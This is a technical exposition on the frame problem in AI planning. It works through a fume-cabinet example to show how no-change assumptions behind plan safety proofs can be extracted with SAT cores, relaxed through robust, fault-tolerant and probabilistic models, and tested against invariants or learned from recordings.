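Meyer, in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, argues that a program should write the framing claims, so that programmers can spend their effort on more interesting properties. His method infers from the postconditions what a routine is supposed to change, and separately computes from the code what it does change. Only the first step carries over to a planning model, and by itself it would infer from open-door's one effect that the fan stays on. A reader commenting on his post objects that many of the things one needs to say cannot be expressed because the vocabulary is missing. The fumes that escape from the cabinet are one example.

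Niemann and colleagues automate less. Their program sorts properties into those the operation clearly changes, those it clearly leaves alone, and ambiguous ones for the modeller to inspect. It starts from the postcondition, follows the invariants to other properties that might have to change, and uses the precondition to try to resolve doubtful cases. If the cabinet's model contained the invariant about the door and the fan, the program would follow it from open-door to fan-on. Without that invariant, it would treat the fan as unaffected. So the sorting saves work on dependences that somebody has already written down.

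### Finding the claims that a proof uses

A reviewer need not read every claim in the model if a program can pick out the ones the proof relies on. Planners that leave the order of some steps open already record part of this information. They give each precondition a *causal link* to the earlier action that makes it true. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) defines a *threat* to a link as an action that makes the condition false and could run between the two actions the link connects. A plan is valid if and only if every precondition has a causal link with no threat, a result that *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) credits to Weld.

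A dummy last action, finish, covers the cabinet's final state by having the goal and fan-on as its preconditions. The link for the fan runs from start-fan to finish, with open-door, load-sample and open-valve in between. If nothing threatens the link, none of these three actions stops the fan, and those are the three claims that regression found. The link for the sample runs from load-sample to finish and spans only open-valve, which gives the one claim used for the goal. But the planner checks the listed effects for threats, so it finds none in open-door when the interlock is missing from the model.

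The list of inertia claims gets longer if the plan leaves the order of actions open. Suppose the plan requires only that the door opens before the sample goes in and that the fan starts before the valve opens, which allows six orders. In some of them the door opens or the sample goes in while the fan is still off, so the proof also needs the claims that opening the door leaves the valve closed and that putting the sample in does too. This makes five claims instead of three.

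*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how chains of causal links can explain why a plan contains a particular action. It also describes a more general approach, which encodes the planning problem in logic and uses deduction to trace why a plan is valid. This approach can handle any safety property that can be written as a formula.

The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values making a logical formula true. *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) describes the standard encoding, which has a copy of every fluent and action for each time step. Its formulas require that each action's preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it, and they include explicit frame axioms in the form of explanation closure. Planners use such an encoding to search for a plan. To audit a finished plan, we fix the actions and use the solver to look for a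 run that violates the safety property.

Write f₀ to f₄ for "the fan is on" in the five states of the cabinet's run, and v₀ to v₄ for "the valve is open". The formula for the audit has four parts:

- the initial values, including ¬f₀ and ¬v₀;
- the effects, including f₁ after start-fan and v₄ after open-valve;
- the twelve no-change claims, such as f₁ ↔ f₂ for open-door and the fan;
- a violation in some state: (v₀ ∧ ¬f₀) ∨ (v₁ ∧ ¬f₁) ∨ … ∨ (v₄ ∧ ¬f₄).

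Each claim gets a label, a new variable that switches it on. The claim about open-door and the fan becomes "label → (f₁ ↔ f₂)". With all twelve labels true, the solver finds that the formula is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no truth values make it true, so the model has no unsafe run of this plan. Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, here a set of labels that is enough for the contradiction.

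The core may contain claims that the proof could do without, so we try removing them one by one. Without the claim that load-sample leaves the door open, the formula is still unsatisfiable, and that claim stays out. Without the claim about open-door and the fan, the solver finds an unsafe run in which the fan stops at the second step and the valve opens at the fourth, so the claim goes back in. If we start from all twelve, then after twelve such tests these remain:

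- open-door leaves the fan as it was (f₁ ↔ f₂);
- load-sample leaves the fan as it was (f₂ ↔ f₃);
- open-valve leaves the fan as it was (f₃ ↔ f₄).

They are the three claims found by hand, and the interlock makes the first one false. If the other premises are labelled too, the minimal core gains the statements that the valve is closed at the start and that start-fan turns on the fan. It doesn't include the effect of open-valve, because opening the valve doesn't affect safety while the fan is running.

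Removing a claim amounts to reading one action loosely for one fluent, so the audit finds where the proof needs the tight reading. The audit can also cover the assumption that nothing happens between actions, which has no formula in the encoding so far. To include it, we can insert a waiting step between each action and the next, with its own no-change claims. For the cabinet, this adds three waiting steps and twelve claims, and the core grows from three claims to six. The three new core claims are that the fan keeps running through each wait, which an overheating motor could make false.

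### More than one minimal core

A core is *minimal* if no claim can be removed from it, but a proof may have several minimal cores. For example, the valve isn't open without ventilation in the state just before it opens. One way to prove this is to show that the fan has kept running, which takes the two claims that open-door and load-sample don't stop it. Another is to show that the valve has stayed closed since the beginning, which takes the three claims that start-fan, open-door and load-sample don't open it. Both sets are minimal, and neither contains the other.

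With the interlock, the first answer is wrong and the second is right. The cabinet is safe in that state, but a reviewer who saw only the first core would conclude that it might not be. So when a reviewer doubts a claim, it makes sense to switch off its label and ask the solver again, since the same plan may have another proof. For the whole run this doesn't help, because every proof that the plan is safe in the final state needs all three claims about the fan. (Changing the plan to avoid a doubtful claim is another matter.)

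A minimal core is not necessarily the smallest one, and finding the smallest takes more searching. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) does this for explanations of why a plan is feasible and optimal, using a program that combines a SAT solver with tools for finding minimal unsatisfiable sets and minimal hitting sets (sets that share at least one element with every set in a given collection). The smallest core isn't always the best for a safety review, because three claims that a reviewer can read off a wiring diagram may be easier to defend than two that require an experiment.

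Silva and colleagues tested how far one can trust cores from a working verifier. Their tool uses the cores to mark which parts of a Dafny program and its specification contributed to a proof, and they compared these marks with human judgements on 252 programs. With the solver's own cores, the tool classed preconditions as necessary in three cases where people had judged them optional. Minimising the cores removed all three errors, but the tool still classed preconditions as unnecessary in six cases where people had judged them required.

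This second kind of error is worse for a safety review because it hides a claim that somebody should check. Silva and colleagues identify one source of it. Dafny translates "for every x" statements in a way that the solver's core doesn't track, so the tool always reports them as unused, even when the proof needs them. No-change claims often have this form, as in "opening one valve leaves every other valve as it was". One can check the tool's list by deleting everything reported as unused and running the proof again.

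### Cores for proofs about all plans

A proof that no plan is unsafe covers runs of any length, so a formula with a fixed number of steps is not enough. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) extend the idea to such proofs in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*. They describe a system by a formula I for its initial states and a formula T for its possible transitions, where T joins several parts by "and". An *inductive validity core* is a set of parts of T from which, together with I, the safety property still follows. It is minimal if removing any one of its parts means the property no longer follows.

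The first example is a filter that repeatedly combines an input with its previous output, takes the absolute value and adds it to a running total. The total is never negative, however the filter combines the two numbers, so the core leaves out the combining step. Tracing dependencies between variables would have kept that step, because it influences the total.

In the version of the cabinet example where open-valve has the precondition fan-on, suppose every no-change claim is a separate part of T, with one claim for true values and one for false. The only minimal core then contains the five claims from the earlier proof about all plans. All five are needed. For example, if open-door could open the valve, the one-step plan open-door would be unsafe.

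The obvious algorithm removes one part at a time and tries to prove the property again. It can be very slow, and for systems with infinitely many states it may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues instead start from the proof the model checker has already found. They first discard the auxiliary invariants that the proof doesn't need, and then take an unsatisfiable core of what is left. The result may not be minimal, and they prove that deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as checking the safety property.

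Ghassabani and colleagues tried this on 476 models with true safety properties. With the solver Z3, computing the core added 17 per cent to the time on average. The cores were on average 21 per cent larger than guaranteed minimal ones, but in one case more than eight times as large. Different solvers and proof methods mostly produced nearly the same core for a given model, though for a few models the cores had little in common. Ghassabani and colleagues suspect that such differences sometimes indicate fault tolerance. For example, if a cabinet has two fans and either is enough, one core would concern the first fan and another the second.

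### Is the list short enough to review?

A large model has thousands of no-change claims to write down, and a tired reviewer approves whatever is on the page. The reviewer may have far fewer to check if the list is cut to the core, since a proof may use only a small part of it. Some evidence for this beyond the cabinet comes from the 81 larger models that Ghassabani and colleagues added to an existing benchmark, where the whole model had on average 2,500 per cent more equations than the core. They warn that this comparison is easy to inflate by adding equations unrelated to the property. The equations were also not limited to no-change claims, and each model had only one property to prove.

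So the reply needs a harder test than one fan and one valve, such as a laboratory with 50 valves, each with its own fan. A 100-step plan starts every fan and opens every valve, with each fan starting before its valve opens. If the model has 200 fluents and each step changes only one, the plan involves 19,900 no-change claims, 199 for each step.

| Safety property | Claims that the proof uses |
|---|---|
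| One particular valve is never open without its fan | 99 |
| No valve is ever open without its fan | 4,950 |
| The 100 fluents that are neither fans nor valves never change | 10,000 |

The first row has one claim for every step except the one that starts the fan. Before that step the valve must stay closed, and after it the fan must stay on. (By the same count, the cabinet's four steps need three claims.) A careful person can check 99 claims in about a day, especially since many will have the same justification. The second property takes 50 times as much work. The third requires that the plan have no side effects on half of the model's fluents. Its proof uses every claim about those fluents, so extracting a core doesn't shorten the list.

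Explanation closure helps in the second case. The reviewer can check for each fan that only its own stop button turns it off, and for each valve that only its own control opens it. This replaces 4,950 questions about whether one action affects one fluent with at most 100 statements, each of which an electrician can compare with a circuit diagram. The statements assert more than the proof needs, because they also cover actions that the plan never takes. If a statement is false only because of such an action, the reviewer can go back to the separate claims in the core for that one fan or valve.

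The same approach reduces the 10,000 claims in the third row to 100 statements of the form "no action in the plan changes this fluent." These are harder to check, because for each one the reviewer must rule out all 100 actions, and the fluent may be something with no circuit diagram, such as the temperature of a bench.

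## Proving safety under weaker assumptions

With strict inertia, the cabinet's model covers only the case where opening the door does not affect the fan. A modeller who hasn't seen the wiring can instead use a model that allows for several possible cabinets, or for a fan that sometimes stops. Fewer plans will then pass the check, but those that do will be safe in more of the cabinets the laboratory might have.

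Much current work keeps the strict rule. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a method that interrupts a language model while it is planning a robot's actions, asks for its current plan, and runs a PDDL validator on it. The method assumes that each action has one definite result, and according to the paper, any guarantee is relative to the supplied task specification. The alternatives below relax different parts of that specification, but each keeps some strict no-change claims.

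### Effects that an action might have

A modeller who isn't sure whether opening the door stops the fan can include that uncertainty in the model. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let an action have *possible* preconditions and effects as well as definite ones. In their example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, so the action of picking up a ball has the possible precondition that the ball is light.

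Each possible precondition or effect is either real or not, so a model with K of them stands for 2ᴷ ordinary models, called *completions*. The inertia default still applies within each completion. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability the modeller assigns to the completions in which it succeeds. Nguyen and his co-authors count a plan as successful if it reaches the goal. For a safety proof, we instead count it as successful if the safety property holds in every state.

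Take three doubts about the cabinet: opening the door, loading the sample and opening the valve might each stop the fan. They give eight completions. The original plan starts the fan first, so it is safe only if none of the three actions stops it, which is true in 1 completion of 8. Now move start-fan to third place:

open-door, load-sample, start-fan, open-valve

The fan is off during the first two steps, so only the uncertainty about open-valve matters, and the plan is safe in 4 of the 8 completions.

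The new order also relies on three no-change claims, two of which the old order did not need: open-door and load-sample must leave the valve closed. The large apparent improvement depends on treating those two as certain, which the count does only because nobody has annotated them. If the modeller doubts them too, there are 32 completions, and the two orders are equally robust.

| Plan | Three doubts about the fan | The same three, and two about the valve |
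|---|---|---|
| start-fan, open-door, load-sample, open-valve | safe in 1 of 8 | safe in 4 of 32 |
| open-door, load-sample, start-fan, open-valve | safe in 4 of 8 | safe in 4 of 32 |
| start-fan, open-door, load-sample, start-fan, open-valve | safe in 4 of 8 | safe in 7 of 32 |

Reordering the plan therefore helps only if a door is less likely to open a valve than to stop a fan. That seems true of most cabinets, and weights can express the difference. If each doubt about the fan has a weight of 0.5 and each doubt about the valve has a weight of 0.01, the original plan has a robustness of 0.125 and the reordered plan 0.49. These figures depend heavily on the modeller's estimates. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, raising one weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers a plan's robustness from 0.75 to 0.55.

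The last plan in the table starts the fan twice. The running fan and the closed valve both provide protection while the door opens and the sample goes in. A planner that looks for the shortest plan under strict inertia will leave out the second start-fan.

None of these completions describes the interlock correctly. In half of them open-door stops the fan, but start-fan can turn it on again while the door is open, which the interlock prevents. To cover the interlock, the modeller can replace the doubt about open-door with a linked one. Opening the door may stop the fan, and if it does, start-fan works only with the door closed. Nguyen and colleagues say their approach can be adapted to linked annotations like this, though they work out only the unlinked kind. Together with the other two doubts about the fan, this again gives eight completions. The original plan is safe in one of them, the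 reordered plan in two, and the plan that closes the door before starting the fan in four.

Every further annotation doubles the number of completions. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, prove that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a formula, which is generally thought to be much harder than finding one. They also describe a planner, PISA, that uses robustness to guide its search and handles much larger problems than their earlier method. Checking that a plan is safe in every completion is easier than computing its robustness, because a SAT solver only has to look for one completion with an unsafe run.

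The most robust plan isn't necessarily a good one. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a planner that returns the plan most likely to reach its goal across a weighted set of candidate models. If we apply the same rule to safety across the 32 completions in the table, the chosen plan is to start the fan twice, which is safe in only 22 per cent of them.

The method also assumes that the real cabinet is one of the completions. When three of the plan's twelve no-change claims are marked as doubtful, the other nine are as strict as before. A modeller can decide which claims to annotate by extracting the ones that a safety proof uses, but an effect that nobody suspects gets no annotation.

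### Doubts that return on every run

A possible effect is uncertain but fixed. If the gripper is faulty, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so trying again is pointless. But the worn fuse that the fan shares with the valve's motor may hold today and blow tomorrow. To describe it, the modeller makes open-valve *non-deterministic*, which means that any of several outcomes may occur each time the action is performed.

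In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023), each action has a nominal effect, the one its designers intend, and may have alternative effects. The planner considers only nominal effects when planning how to reach the goal, but also considers the alternatives when deciding whether an action is safe. This method needs no probabilities, so it suits alternatives that occur too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency.

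The asymmetry also makes sense for no-change claims. If the sample unexpectedly falls out, the laboratory loses some time reloading it, but if the fan unexpectedly stops, the valve may already be open. A modeller can therefore keep strict inertia for the sample and weaken it for the fan. But if one alternative effect of open-valve is that the fan stops, the planner will never open the valve, however rarely the fuse blows.

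### Changes that come from outside

Annotations on actions don't cover outside events, such as a motor overheating or a colleague flipping the switch. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, add a list of events to the planning model. Like an action, an event has a precondition, an add list and a delete list, but it can occur whenever its precondition holds, without the agent choosing it. A fixed sequence of actions is a *robust plan* if it can run to the end and reach the goal whatever events occur.

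Checking every combination of events separately would take too long, so the method keeps two sets as it goes through the plan: facts that events may have made true and facts that events may have made false. It updates the sets when an action sets a fact. The plan passes if no action's precondition or part of the goal is among the facts that may be false.

To use this check for safety, we give open-valve the precondition fan-on and add fan-on to the goal. Let the event motor-trip turn off a running fan at any time. The original plan then fails as follows:

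- start-fan turns the fan on, so motor-trip can occur, and fan-on joins the facts that may be false;
- open-door and load-sample do nothing to turn the fan back on, so fan-on stays in that set;
- open-valve requires fan-on, which may be false, so the method rejects the plan.

The reordered plan fails too, because the motor can trip between start-fan and open-valve. No order of the steps is safe against a motor trip.

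Some events are easier to handle. Suppose that instead of motor-trip, a colleague may switch off the fan at a panel whose switch works only while the valve is closed. The plan is still unsafe as a fixed sequence, because the colleague may use the switch just before the valve opens. Chrpa and colleagues address this with *safe states*. A state is safe if events alone cannot lead from it to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. If we count an open valve without ventilation as a dead end, every state with a closed valve is safe, because no event opens the valve. A controller can pause there, check the fan, restart it if necessary, and open the valve once the fan is on.

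Chrpa and colleagues tried the method on an underwater vehicle that collects samples while ships cross its path, and on a game with platforms that shrink and disappear. It succeeded in all 1,200 runs, 100 on each of twelve problems. A planner that ignored events and replanned only when its next action became impossible succeeded in 1 to 98 runs out of 100, depending on the problem. But the method requires experts to say in advance which states are safe, and the agent may wait in a safe state forever. In the laboratory, a valve might never open, so the plan would fail without causing an accident.

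*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) applies a similar policy to a rover. In one test, a component overheats after the rover replaces a module, though none of the rover's actions causes this. Four of the rover's runs ended in a "certified hold", and the rover took no irreversible action in them.

The safe-state method also assumes that the agent and the environment take turns, so that nothing can happen between the controller's look at the fan and its next action. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, drop this assumption. They let any finite sequence of events occur before the first action and after each action, and they ask for a fixed plan that succeeds without looking. The cabinet could have such a plan if there were an action, lock-panel, that disabled the colleague's switch:

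lock-panel, start-fan, open-door, load-sample, open-valve

The proof now needs three more no-change claims, that start-fan, open-door and load-sample each leave the panel locked. But it no longer depends on how quick the colleague is.

To verify a plan exactly, Chrpa and Karpas use an ordinary planner to search for a sequence of events that makes one of the plan's actions impossible or spoils the goal. If the planner proves that no such sequence exists, the plan is robust. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. They also give a polynomial-time check that never accepts a plan that events could ruin, but it rejects some robust plans. In one example, a ship has fuel for only two moves. The check never removes "full tank" from the ship's possible fuel levels, so every point on the ship's route counts as reachable.

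Chrpa and Karpas also tested eighteen plans from a planner that ignored events, all for problems that had a robust plan. The exact method and the quick one accepted the same eight. Each check took less than a third of a second, whereas generating robust plans took up to 14 minutes for a single problem.

Both papers need a list of events, and if an event is missing from it, the proof can go wrong in the same way as with a missing effect. Proofs about concurrent programs, which run at the same time and share data, offer another way to describe interference. In the rely-guarantee method, which the computer scientist Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s, the proof for one program includes a *rely condition*, a limit on what the other programs may change. The cabinet's rely condition could be:

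(fan-on → fan-on′) ∧ (¬fan-on ∧ ¬valve-open → ¬valve-open′)

A prime marks the value after a step by anyone else. The rely condition assumes that nobody else stops a running fan or opens the valve while the fan is off. Other people may open the door or take out the sample as often as they like. Any number of such steps may occur at any point, so the proof has to show that every fact it uses stays true after all of them. The rely condition ensures this for the two facts used here, "the fan is on" and, before the fan starts, "the valve is closed".

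A modeller who lists events names the outside changes that can happen, and any change left off the list counts as impossible. A rely condition instead rules out particular changes and leaves all others possible. Forgetting the clause about the fan would therefore make the proof fail, whereas forgetting an event can make it succeed wrongly. However, somebody has to make the rely condition true. Each program has a *guarantee condition* that limits its own changes, and a separate proof shows that the program keeps to it. For a colleague, a notice on the switch may be enough. The condition on the motor is a claim about its reliability, so the laboratory needs evidence for it.

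Both approaches still assume that the plan's own actions change only what the model says they change. A plan that is robust against every event on the list will still open the valve without ventilation if the model omits the interlock.

### A limited number of surprises

A plan that cannot be safe against every failure may still be safe if only a few occur. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, introduced plans that still work if up to *n* faults occur along the way. This guarantee is stronger than working only if all goes well, but weaker than working whatever happens.

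Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning: Complexity and Compilation*, gives a general definition of fault-tolerant plans. Each action has one or more primary effects and may have exceptional ones, each of which counts as a certain number of faults. A *κ-plan* reaches the goal on every run with at most κ faults in total. In one example, a robot crosses a map where some roads can give it a flat tyre, and spare tyres lie at two places. If the planner ignores faults, the robot drives to its destination without collecting a spare. To tolerate one flat tyre, it picks up a spare on the way. To tolerate two, it collects both spares before taking the risky roads.

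The bound also makes planning easier. If every action has only one primary effect, finding a κ-plan for a fixed κ is no harder in the worst case than ordinary planning. Planning for every possible outcome is in a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder. But Domshlak's exceptional effects have to appear in the action descriptions, so the bound limits how often known faults occur and doesn't account for unknown ones.

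*Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no such list. Any action may fail for any reason, up to K failures in total, and the agent must still be able to reach the goal without repeating a failed action. Aineto and colleagues argue that a bound is reasonable because nobody meets many car accidents or closed petrol stations on one trip. They also assume that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, which applies the inertia default to failures. Their bound doesn't cover the interlock, because open-door opens the door as intended and the fan stops as well, so no action has failed.

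To cover the interlock, we can bound the number of unexpected changes. Let a *deviation* be a change that an action makes to a fluent its description doesn't mention. A plan tolerates κ deviations if no run with at most κ of them violates the safety property. The cabinet's plan has twelve places where a deviation could occur, one for each no-change claim, and it tolerates none, because one deviation can stop the fan. Reordering the actions doesn't help, because any plan that reaches the goal contains open-valve, and the fan might stop at that step. With two fans, either of which is enough, the plan would tolerate one deviation.

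The labelled formula that finds the claims a proof uses can also test for this tolerance. We let the SAT solver switch off any κ of the claims and look for an unsafe run. If it finds none, the plan tolerates κ deviations. Checking each combination separately would be practical only for small models. The cabinet has 66 pairs of claims, but the 50-valve laboratory, whose plan involved 19,900 claims, has about 198 million pairs.

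Bounding unexpected changes instead of failures also affects what the agent can be assumed to observe. Domshlak assumes that the agent sees the whole state after each action and chooses its next step accordingly. If start-fan fails, the controller sees that the fan is off and tries again. But nobody may be looking at the fan when the door opens, so a plan must either include a check or be safe without one.

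Counting deviations also becomes less reliable. If a plan opens the door ten times and restarts the fan after each closing, the interlock causes ten deviations, although the model contains only one mistake. A bound of one deviation would exclude that plan's real behaviour. We could count mistakes in the model instead, by giving all ten claims about open-door and the fan a single label. Two deviations may also have one cause. The cabinet with two fans tolerates the loss of either, but a power cut stops both. The argument about accidents and petrol stations works because one driver's misfortunes are mostly unrelated, whereas the fluents in a laboratory often depend on the same power supply.

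A proof that a plan is safe under κ deviations does not show that it is safe under κ + 1. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (Pineda et al., 2013) reports near-optimal performance even when more faults occur than the plan allows for, as long as the agent keeps replanning. But this result is about performance, and replanning comes too late if the extra fault has already left the valve open without ventilation.

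### Giving persistence a probability

A probabilistic model allows any number of deviations but makes large numbers unlikely, whereas a bound of two rules out a third. Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa proposed in 1989 that a fact should have a *survivor function*, which gives the probability that the fact is still true some time after it was last known to be true. A common choice is exponential decay. If a fan stops on average once in 100 hours of running, the chance that it is still running after t hours is e^(−t/100), which is 99 per cent after an hour and 79 per cent after a day. In the Yale shooting problem, a survivor function would supply the missing information about how long a gun stays loaded.

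Exponential decay also assumes that a fan is as likely to stop in its tenth hour as in its first. This is badly wrong for a motor that always overheats after ten minutes.

In a model without clock times, the decay can apply per step. Suppose a running fan keeps running through each step with probability 0.99. In the original plan, it must keep running through three steps, which has probability 0.99³, or about 0.970. If start-fan is moved to third place, the fan must keep running only through open-valve, which has probability 0.99. The reordering cuts the risk from about 3 per cent to 1 per cent, provided that the valve is certain to stay closed while the door opens and the sample goes in.

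A safety proof for a long plan needs much more reliable no-change claims than a proof for a short one. A proof about one valve in the laboratory with 50 valves used 99 no-change claims. If each is true with probability 0.99 and they are independent, they are all true with probability 0.37. To raise this to 0.99, each claim would have to be true with probability 0.9999, and the laboratory would need test data to support that figure.

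Multiplying the probabilities assumes that surviving one step doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. For the three steps of the original plan, this assumption barely raises the probability that can be proved. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the fan, the chance that at least one does is at most 3 per cent, however the steps are related. So the fan keeps running with a probability of at least 0.97, compared with 0.9703 under independence. A safety proof can use 0.97 without assuming independence.

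With two fans, independence matters far more. If each has a 3 per cent chance of stopping, and they are independent, both stop with a probability of 0.0009, or about once in 1,100 runs. If every stop is due to a power cut that affects both fans, both stop about once in 33 runs. Wear can also link failures. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) lets a robot's chance of losing an actuator depend on its state and on how much it has used the actuator. The planner sometimes saves critical actuators for later, which would not help if use didn't wear them out.

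The difference between the faulty gripper and the worn fuse matters again when a plan is run repeatedly. Suppose the reordered plan is run 100 times with a 1 per cent risk of an accident each time. If the risk is independent on every run, the chance of no accident is 37 per cent. If the 1 per cent reflects doubt about how this cabinet is wired, there is a 99 per cent chance of no accident and a 1 per cent chance of 100 accidents. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases. An average over many cabinets doesn't help with a cabinet that has an interlock, because the fan's chance of surviving open-door there is zero.

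Probabilities also need a place in the logic. Bacchus and colleagues treat a noisy action as one of several deterministic actions, without the agent knowing which one took place. A robot that tries to advance by 0.7 metres may really advance by 0.8, and each actual distance is a separate action with one definite result. For the cabinet, opening the door would be either open-door-1, which leaves the fan alone, or open-door-2, which stops it. The successor-state axiom for the fan becomes:

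fan-on(do(a, s)) ↔ a = start-fan ∨ (fan-on(s) ∧ a ≠ stop-fan ∧ a ≠ open-door-2)

A statement is provable after the noisy action if it holds in every state that might result. Given probabilities for the action's two versions, one can also calculate how likely the statement is to be true. This approach keeps Reiter's solution to the frame problem and its completeness assumption, so the axiom still excludes any cause of a stopped fan that isn't listed in it.

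*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) describes a program that learns the effects of actions from examples. Each rule it learns lists a few likely outcomes with their probabilities, plus a *noise outcome* that covers everything too rare or too complicated to list. The noise outcome has a probability but no description of the state that follows. When a robot knocks over a pile of blocks, for example, the rule doesn't have to specify where each block lands.

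A noise outcome weakens all of an action's no-change claims, including claims about changes that nobody has thought of. A safety proof has to assume the worst and count any noise as an accident. If each of the cabinet's four steps has a 1 per cent chance of noise, the plan is safe with a probability of at least 0.96. Reordering the steps doesn't change this figure, because noise at any step might open the valve or stop the fan. Instead of assuming that the list of changes is complete, the modeller now claims only that unlisted changes occur in at most 1 per cent of steps.

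### What has to stay fixed

We could try to avoid all these choices by assuming that any action may change any fluent it doesn't mention, but then we could prove almost nothing about the cabinet. After start-fan, we know that the fan is on, so that state is safe. After any other action, the fan may be off and the valve open. The only plans we can prove safe are the empty plan and plans that only start the fan. If outside events may also change anything, we can't prove even those safe.

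Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, make a related objection to listing failure as a possible effect of every action. With failure always listed, we can no longer conclude that an action normally succeeds when there is no evidence to the contrary. Similarly, if a model says that anything may stop the fan, we cannot draw the ordinary conclusion that the fan is still running when someone opens the door of a well-built cabinet.

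The case where every action may stop the fan, but only open-valve can open the valve, is less extreme. A controller in that cabinet can always stay safe by never opening the valve. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) studies whether some policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) can avoid failure from a given state, and deliberately leaves aside whether the policy reaches a goal. Every state with a closed valve would pass that test, even though the laboratory could not get any work done with the valve always closed.

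A plan that also reaches the goal must contain open-valve, and its safety proof needs the premise that the fan keeps running through that step. Reordering the plan or adding actions cannot remove this premise, because fan-on is not an effect of open-valve. The laboratory could fit a valve with a spring that closes it whenever the airflow stops. The safety proof would then not need the premise about the fan, since the valve would be closed if the fan stopped. It would depend instead on the spring, and on the premise that neither the plan's steps nor anything between them has broken it.

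## Testing the assumption before a plan is run

Before running the plan, the laboratory can look for evidence that the no-change claims in its safety proof are true. The easiest test uses only the text of the model.

### Checking descriptions against invariants

A *state invariant* is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. If an action, as the model describes it, leads from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that doesn't, either the supposed invariant is false or the description omits an effect.

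In *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, Foo, Peppas and Zhang extract candidate invariants from action descriptions. They assume that an action deletes a fact because that fact could not remain true alongside the facts the action adds. In their main example, a robot takes block X off block Y and puts it on the table. The description adds "X is on the table" and "Y is clear", and deletes "X is on Y". The resulting candidate invariants are that no block is both on the table and on another block, and that no block is clear while another block is on it.

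They then run the method in reverse, blanking out the delete list and the precondition and trying to recover them. After the action, X is on the table, so by the first invariant it can't also be on Y, and "X is on Y" must go on the delete list. This recovers the missing effect but not the original precondition that X be clear. Without that precondition, the robot may move X with a tower of blocks on top of it.

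The method finds nothing in the cabinet's model, because none of its four actions deletes anything. Suppose a colleague adds a fifth action, press-opener, for the door's electric opener. It requires fan-on, adds door-open and deletes fan-on. This gives the candidate invariant

¬(door-open ∧ fan-on)

and open-door breaks it, because in the model it leads from {fan-on} to {fan-on, door-open}. The colleague's description has exposed a possible omission in someone else's.

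There may be no omission, because the opener's button may stop the fan through a wiring mistake unrelated to the door. Foo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an action turns on two switches and makes "the light is off" false. Either switch is enough to turn on the light if they are wired in parallel, but both are needed if they are wired in series. The description fits both circuits, so the method produces candidate invariants for each. Foo and colleagues suggest using such candidates to decide which experiments to run or what to ask the person who wrote the description. For the cabinet, the experiment is to start the fan, open the door by hand and see whether the fan stops.

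An effect missing from the model can also satisfy every invariant. If loading the sample makes the door swing shut, that breaks no rule about doors and fans. And if everyone who worked on the model forgot the interlock, there is no description to extract the invariant from.

### Learning only what the recordings support

A program that learns the model from recordings can also miss the interlock if the staff never opened the door while the fan was running. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how a learner can omit an effect for this reason and still produce only plans that work.

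Their learner receives recordings of successful runs, with the value of every fluent before and after each action. It may not experiment, because they had in mind cases where a failed action is too costly, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient. For each action, the learner makes two cautious choices:

- it makes a precondition of every value that was present before the action in all the recordings;
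- it lists as an effect every new value that at least one recording shows the action producing.

The list of preconditions is therefore as long as the recordings allow, and the list of effects is as short as they allow. A short list of effects sounds dangerous for a safety proof. But suppose that opening the door always turns the fan off, and that no recording shows a fan stopping:

1. Since the effect always occurs, the fan was off after every recorded opening.
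2. Since no recording shows the fan stopping, it was also off before every recorded opening.
3. The learner therefore makes "the fan is off" a precondition of open-door.
4. The learned model allows the door to open only when the fan is already off, and in that case the missing effect makes no difference.

Stern and Juba call a learned model *safe* if it allows an action only where the real action is possible, and then predicts the same next state. The four steps show that the prediction is correct. An action's real preconditions held every time it was recorded, so the learner's list includes all of them, and the model allows the action only where it is possible. Lifschitz's theorem assumes conditions (i) and (ii), the inertia default for true and false facts. For the learned model, these conditions follow from the recordings, provided the recordings are complete and each action has the same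 effects every time.

Take the cabinet with the interlock, and suppose the only recording is of its one safe plan:

open-door, load-sample, close-door, start-fan, open-valve

Each action was recorded once, so the learner makes the whole state that preceded it a precondition. In this model, only the recorded plan reaches the goal, and the original plan, which opens the door with the fan running, is impossible.

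A second recording could show somebody opening the door with the fan running. If the fan stops, the learner adds this effect to open-door. If the fan keeps running, the learner drops the precondition about the fan, and the model then contains the no-change claim that the safety proof depends on. One observation is enough to justify this claim, because an effect that always occurs would have shown up.

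The cost of this caution is that the learner rejects many plans that would work. Stern and Juba calculate how many recordings are enough to keep such rejections rare. With A actions, F fluents and at most d values for each fluent, the number is

m ≥ (2 ln d) × (A/ε) × (F + log₂(2A/δ))

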